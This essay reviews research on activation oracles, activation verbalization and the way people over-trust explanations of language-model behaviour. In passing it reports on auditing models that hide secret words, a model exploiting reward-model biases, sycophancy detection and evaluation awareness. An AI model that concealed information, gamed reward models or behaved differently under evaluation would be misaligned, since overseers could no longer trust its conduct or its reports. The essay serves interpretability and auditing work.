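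Most of the training set's roughly one million examples ask the oracles to predict the words just before or after the activations. Others ask about the instructions a model had received, or pose yes-or-no questions about a text. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that hinted at a secret word. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such auditing tasks, they matched or beat every other method, including questioning the model directly. However, they had no training in expressing uncertainty and often guessed.

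### How the wording affects the reply

For the tests with secrets, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and used whichever did better on a separate set of prompts. The wording can matter a lot. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo then gave an oracle activations from 16 of these replies, including activations from the recommendation itself. The oracle said "walk" in 2 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give. It correctly identified the recommendation in 7 cases when asked what the model was recommending, and in 11 when asked whether the model would say "walk or drive".

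The most successful wording also reveals the most, because it names the two possible answers. Coin tosses would get 11 or more out of 16 right about a tenth of the time. The result is more convincing than those odds suggest, because the oracle chose "drive" 19 times out of 23 when given activations from unrelated texts. Without this check, nobody could have judged how much evidence an answer of "walk" provided. The study is small and covers one question, but it suggests that a failed reply may reflect the wording rather than the activation.

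The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeating the question with the options reversed, because the oracle may favour whichever comes last.

Yes-or-no questions have their own bias. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. When they asked whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic (tailored to please the user), the oracle's accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than chance. But when they compared a sycophantic case with an ordinary one, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic case 83 per cent of the time, so it had information that its one-word answer didn't convey.

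### Replies that don't come from the activation

In Jo's experiment, the oracle also answered "walk" for five of six runs in which the model went on to recommend driving. It read activations from just before the recommendation. Jo suggests that the model was leaning towards walking and switched late. The oracle, itself a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, may instead have recognised the car-wash question and given its own usual answer.

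An oracle can also infer the text near the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. If the text has just mentioned modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the reply may be true but adds nothing to the transcript. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed a test to prevent this. They gave Qwen3-32B problems with and without some necessary information, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool, and took activations from phrases that occurred in both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. It may have failed to read the activations, or those activations may not have contained the information.

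In another test, nearly half of the oracle's replies were too vague to be useful. Vagueness is a common way to keep a short answer from being false, and a narrow question prevents it only if the possible replies are also specific.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied two forerunners of activation oracles, including LatentQA, which also trains a model to answer questions about activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LatentQA was right 64 per cent of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, and so was an ordinary copy of the same model that received only the text. A test like this can't show that a method reads anything from activations beyond the input.

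They then trained target models on facts about invented people and used LatentQA to answer questions about them, using activations from prompts that didn't contain the facts. LatentQA named the right country 72 per cent of the time when the facts matched what a person's name would suggest. This fell to 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when the names and countries were entirely fictional. The replies apparently came from the answering model's own associations. In a reversed test, where the answering model was trained on the facts and the target wasn't, the answers still matched the facts 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question.

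Newer oracles do somewhat better. On a similar test with shuffled facts, Karvonen and colleagues report about 14 per cent for open models and 35 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so some of the information must come from the activations. But a user can't tell which replies draw on them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends always asking the question again without activations. In one of their experiments, on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes did better without them.

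Repeating a question also helps. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a model's secret word ten times and accepted a reply only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases produced an accepted reply. The method replaces false answers with visible omissions. It wouldn't catch an error that the oracle makes every time, such as one that comes from its own knowledge.

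### Rebuilding the text before answering

When a single model both reads the activation and answers the question, nobody can see which step caused a wrong answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) proposes separating the two steps. One model, the inverter, receives an activation from the end of a short passage and tries to write out the passage, without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions from this text alone, so a person can check whether the text supports the answers.

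The inverter first learns to reproduce passages word for word. It then writes eight versions of each passage, and further training teaches it to prefer the better ones. A version scores well if another model can use it to answer questions about the passage's gist and details, and if its names and numbers are right. With a small inverter reading Llama 3.1 8B's activations, several rounds of this second stage raised the gist score from 34.6 to 62.5 per cent. The full system outperformed the strongest of the earlier methods, including an activation oracle, by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and up to 9.3 on detail.

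The largest difference was in invented details. For short summaries of patients' notes, the earlier methods made up a patient's name in 87 to 99 per cent of cases, and the new system did so in 10 per cent. But the new system recovered the real name in only 3 per cent of cases, compared with up to 9 per cent for the earlier methods. It got the patient's sex right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as the answering model with no text, while the earlier methods were almost always right. Later rounds of training also made the texts more repetitive.

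This approach makes text inversion the purpose of the system rather than a confounding factor. It suits questions about what a passage contained. But a perfect inverter would return only the prompt, which researchers usually have already, so the method isn't designed to show what the model concluded from the prompt or how. It also loses part of the advantage of a narrow question, because the inverter writes its text without access to the question, and those 50 or so words have to serve every possible question.

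### Knowing what to ask

Even if every reply were true, together they might not explain the outcome. In the loan example, the bank would still have refused if any one of the five causes had been missing, so someone who asked about them one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered. To avoid this mistake, the questioner would also have to ask about combinations. Five causes have 31 combinations, and a hundred features have more than 10³⁰.

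Questions about changes to the prompt also can't distinguish methods that always give the same outputs, such as carrying and estimating. Distinguishing them requires questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that when an oracle answers such questions, researchers still can't build up an understanding of the mechanism, because the oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer.

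Someone also has to think of the right question. Guo and colleagues trained models that can report whether a hint mattered, but only if the question mentions the hint. To ask the right question about the model that recommended chocolate for soup, someone would have had to suspect that it was exploiting the biases of reward models.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave a model two similar logic problems, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered both with "Noor is the youngest". The paper's method, which proposes many phrases and ranks them by how well they match an activation, found "youngest person" for the consistent problem and "contradiction between the statements" for the other. Asking only whom the model considered the youngest would have produced the same answer both times and missed this important difference.

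## What readers make of long and short descriptions

A reader who doesn't know which question to ask could try reading everything instead. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The table uses this speed, and assumes three quarters of a word per token, to compare the time needed to read a 10,000-token transcript with the time needed to read descriptions of the activations behind it.

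| What there is to read | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One sixty-word description | 60 | 15 seconds |
| The transcript itself | 7,500 | 32 minutes |
| 130 tokens on each of 500 positions | 48,750 | 3.4 hours |
| 130 tokens on every position | 975,000 | 68 hours |
| 500 tokens on every position | 3,750,000 | 263 hours |

The last row comes to six and a half working weeks of reading, for a transcript that takes half an hour to read. This is an underestimate, because Brysbaert's figure is for ordinary prose. Text from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is choppy and partly false, so a careful reader would have to slow down and check it.

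### The effort of using a longer explanation

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how people do when they have to use an explanation, not just read it. They told participants that a machine learning system had worked out which foods or drugs suited various aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The explanation was a set of two, five or ten rules, each linking conditions such as the weather and the alien's mood to kinds of food. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or judge whether changing one condition would make a difference.

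Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 367, mainly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. Correct answers took about one second longer for each extra rule and about two seconds longer for each extra item in a rule's conclusion. Participants also rated longer explanations as harder to use. But length had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty slowed them down rather than causing mistakes. The practice questions had also removed many of the people most likely to make mistakes.

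New concepts slowed participants more than extra lines did. Each combination of conditions that they had to treat as a unit added about six seconds. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when such a combination was named and defined separately than when it was written out inside the rules. The researchers had expected names to help, and they suggest that separate definitions may make an explanation harder to scan.

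Descriptions of networks save words by naming groups of features. A doctor understands "preeclampsia" quickly because they already know the concept. A name that a researcher invented for an unfamiliar group may make the description shorter but slower to use.

These experiments can't show what readers lose when an explanation is too short, because the rules were always complete. Lage and colleagues cite other studies on this question, with mixed results. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied how much of the truth an explanation of a recommendation system contained, and found that completeness was important for understanding the system accurately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) found that people predicted a house-price model's output less accurately when its explanation was longer.

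### From silence to absence

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow certain maxims. One is the maxim of quantity, which is to be as informative as the conversation requires but no more (summarised in Hong and Roth, 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*). Listeners expect speakers to follow it, so if a teacher says that some of the students passed, most people will conclude that others failed, because a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would have said so.

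The same reasoning makes a short list of causes seem complete. Listeners assume that the speaker knows the causes and would mention any that mattered, so if the speaker mentions only two, they conclude that no others mattered. This conclusion is usually safe between people who know their subject, but much less safe for a description of a neural network. A model may explain its own answer without access to the causes, and a researcher may have left some out to make a diagram readable.

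*Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) points out that people also leave out what they expect the listener to know. Readers therefore can't tell from the description alone whether a missing cause seemed too obvious to mention or played no part.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report a short explanation that can easily lead to this mistake. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

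The principle may still have been one of the model's reasons. Suppose avoiding action counts for 1 and sparing the women for 2 (these numbers are invented). In the first version, both favour continuing straight, which wins 3 to 0. In the second, sparing the women favours swerving, which wins 2 to 1. On these numbers, the explanation included a real cause but omitted a stronger one. A reader who took the principle to be the only reason would expect the model to continue straight in both versions.

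Mayne and colleagues had five other models read the explanation and predict the second answer, and all five got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The researchers recorded only one answer per model to each version, so some of the change could be random, though it would be a coincidence for two models to vary randomly in the same way. The predictors were all models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would make the same mistake.

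Readers' preference for simple explanations may make them less likely to wonder what is missing. Lage and colleagues cite a finding by Tania Lombrozo (2007), from general psychology rather than AI research, that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. In everyday life this preference often makes sense. If two independent causes each occur one time in ten, they occur together only one time in a hundred, so a single cause is often the better guess. But Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied, so a single-cause explanation of a language model's behavior is usually incomplete.

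### Overestimating one's own understanding

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, and then to explain how these worked. People lowered their ratings after trying, and Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) review this research in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* and report that the illusion is stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or stories. One proposed cause is that people who can name the main parts of a system assume they know how the whole thing works, and a short description of a network gives readers a list of its main parts.

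Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI system produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders looking at loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, which combined the votes of a hundred decision trees. For each request, a table showed how many percentage points each fact about the borrower had added to or subtracted from the predicted risk. Participants then wrote out how they thought the system worked, predicted its output on eight questions, and saw how well they had done. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

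| Average rating after | 40 supervised participants | 107 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing out how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

A rating of 4 meant participants thought they understood the relative importance of each kind of fact. Yet the supervised group predicted only 2.85 of the eight outputs correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After seeing this, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before reading any explanations.

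The drop may partly reflect how hard the questions were. Because everyone who took the test had seen explanations, the study doesn't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions. It does show that the explanations raised people's confidence in their understanding to a level that a short test did not support.

Explanations can also inflate people's opinion of the system. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) studied systems that answer questions about images. Participants rated every ability higher when they saw explanations, although the answers were wrong. The researchers had expected the explanations to expose the systems' trouble with colours.

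### Predicting a model's other answers

One test of an explanation is whether it lets people predict what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation is precise if the model's answers match such expectations. This is a better test of what people have learned than their ratings of their own understanding, which are a poor guide.

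For yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, people's expectations matched GPT-4's answers in 81 to 84 per cent of cases and the older GPT-3.5's in about 77 per cent. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there. People's judgments of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01), while different people's judgments of plausibility correlated at 0.39.

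This measure leaves out cases where readers assume that whatever an explanation doesn't mention has no effect. Chen and colleagues told participants to predict an answer only if the explanation implied one, which excluded roughly 40 per cent or more of the follow-up questions. Ordinary readers get no such instruction, so if an explanation never mentions gender, they may confidently but wrongly predict that changing the gender will make no difference.

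Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. Hong and Roth did, with 28 participants and explanations by GPT-4. Participants correctly predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation and 63.4 per cent of the time with one. That difference is about 15 right answers out of 700 and may well be due to chance. But participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale with explanations.

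Participants did best when the explanation contained a rule they could apply directly to the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, they were often unsure. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail.

Larger studies use language models as the readers, with more encouraging results. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations by 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease and income. They measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation achieved,

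(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for instance, the explanation has achieved 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The actual figures ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent. In a smaller share of cases, from about 6 to 9 per cent for the leading models, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

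Models may be poor substitutes for human readers, though. In Hong and Roth's study, a model's predictions agreed with people's only about 60 per cent of the time. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a model can also make its predictions largely without using the explanation. They had models predict how a classifier would label texts, using a test set on which the classifier was wrong half the time. On several datasets, a model that knew only the task and the label names predicted more than 70 per cent of the classifier's outputs.

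A high score is therefore not evidence that an explanation helped, unless researchers compare it with the score the model gets without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did. A small improvement may mean either that the explanation contains little information or that solving the task directly was easier for the model than using the explanation.

With that caution, model readers can help separate the effect of an explanation's length from that of its content. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had models answer questions about a passage and measured which of its sentences most influenced each answer. They then told GPT-5 mini which sentences these were and had it predict the models' answers to other questions about the passage.

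| What the predictor learned | Gain in exact predictions, averaged over three models |
|---|---|
| The most influential sentence | 13.8 points |
| The three most influential sentences | 16.9 points |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten more fluently | 2.1 points |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 points |

The first sentence provided most of the benefit, and two more added only 3 points. Rewriting the sentence fluently helped no more than quoting it. The longest explanations, which gave step-by-step reasoning, helped most, but much of their content wasn't specific to the model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18, so most of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage, not about how Llama 3 in particular had used it.

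Extra text may be useless if it leaves out what caused the behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The five-word explanation "The parameter names misled it" is enough for a reader to predict that renaming them would make the mistake less common.

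The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, using the transcript either alone or with a tool for reading activations. With an NLA, it could get descriptions of up to 160 token positions. These descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they explicitly connected the two in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Predictions were no more accurate with the NLA or the other tools than with the transcript alone. Reading many such descriptions might therefore teach someone a lot about what the model was representing without showing them what would change its answer.

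### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Evidence suggests that longer explanations do not make readers more cautious, even if short ones seem more complete than they are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 179 people judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Some answers came with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and others with short ones of 24 to 34 words. The rest came with only a statement of the model's confidence, about nine words in all.

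People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, their confidence was higher for the right one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with the nine-word statements, compared with 50 per cent for pure guessing.

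*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that simply having an explanation had a similar effect. Explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared a model's full reasoning with shorter texts. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult exam problems with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw one kind of explanation. The last column shows how often participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

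| Explanation shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points compared with no explanation, and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures don't quite support their conclusion that the full reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. That conclusion fits the one-sided arguments better, since they increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

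The last column is more worrying because participants found the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. A different model had written those arguments afterwards, to defend an answer it was given. Readers can evidently get a strong sense of how a model works from a text that contains no information about that model.

None of the people in these experiments read an account of a network's features. Lage and colleagues' participants read rules the researchers had written by hand, and Chromik and colleagues' participants read how facts about borrowers affected a model's predictions. In the other studies, people mostly read a language model's reasons for its answer. This related research suggests that readers of an attribution graph's summary would probably also think it more complete than it is, since they have even less chance to check it against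 their own knowledge. Specialists may behave differently from the students and online workers who took part.

### Making omissions visible

Stating an explanation's coverage seems the most direct remedy. In the loan example with five causes, the bank could add that existing debt and the missed payment made up 65 of the 100 points. This tells the reader that something is missing and roughly how much. But someone has to measure the final description's coverage first, and nobody has done this for published accounts of attribution graphs.

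Chromik and colleagues' experiment suggests that coverage figures wouldn't be enough on their own. Participants could see the size of every contribution of at least one percentage point to a borrower's predicted risk, and the contributions added up to the difference between that risk and the average. The explanations covered nearly all of each prediction, but participants still overestimated how well they understood the system. Knowing what produced one output doesn't tell a reader how the same facts would combine in another case, so a coverage figure would need to be labeled as applying to one answer only.

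Another remedy is to name what the description leaves out. Grice's reasoning suggests that this should work, because a speaker who mentions other causes no longer implies that the list is complete. For the patient with suspected preeclampsia, the added sentence "It also considered gallbladder disorders" takes under two seconds to read. A general warning that other factors may have contributed is shorter still, but if every description includes it, the reader learns nothing from it about a particular description. Naming the largest omission is more useful, but the writer can do so only if the omission is known. Where error terms hide part of the computation, the most honest wording is that some of the causes are unknown.

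Palod and colleagues tested a related remedy, which is to show readers arguments for and against an answer, though these concern whether the answer is right and not which causes are missing. Participants who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw no explanation. The result is promising but weak, because each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers and chance could easily produce a difference of 7 points. Kulesza and colleagues' finding about completeness also supports disclosure, but it comes from a recommendation system.

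Descriptions could also come in layers, with a sentence first, then a paragraph, then the full graph. Most readers would then spend seconds instead of hours. But *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations reduce people's wish to ask for more, so someone satisfied with the first sentence may never reach the paragraph that corrects it. The first layer should therefore include anything that would change the reader's conclusion, even if it contributed little to the output. More detail is not always safer, either. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues (2015) of medical decision-support systems, in which very detailed explanations led to over-reliance, while short or missing ones reduced trust.

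Wording can convey how reliable a claim is. Steyvers and colleagues looked at what would happen if a model wrote "I am not sure" when its internal confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. They selected responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, so nobody used such a system. For those responses, people's confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To word a description of a computation this way, the writer would first need to know how often each kind of claim is true. With NLA text, for example, the writer could word a claim about the general theme more confidently than a claim about a name.

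The last remedy is to have readers make predictions before they trust an explanation. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) similarly proposes that tasks after an explanatory video could show learners what they haven't understood. Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that feedback on predictions matters more than making them. Making predictions didn't lower people's ratings of their own understanding, and the supervised group's average rose slightly. The ratings fell when people saw how many predictions they had gotten wrong.

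Claims about a model's behaviour are easy to test, because anyone with access to the model can change the prompt and run it again. A reader of GPT-5.2's explanation could use it to predict the model's answer with the men and women swapped. Running the swapped prompt would show within seconds that the explanation was missing something. Testing a claim about internal steps, such as carrying the 1, requires an experiment inside the network.
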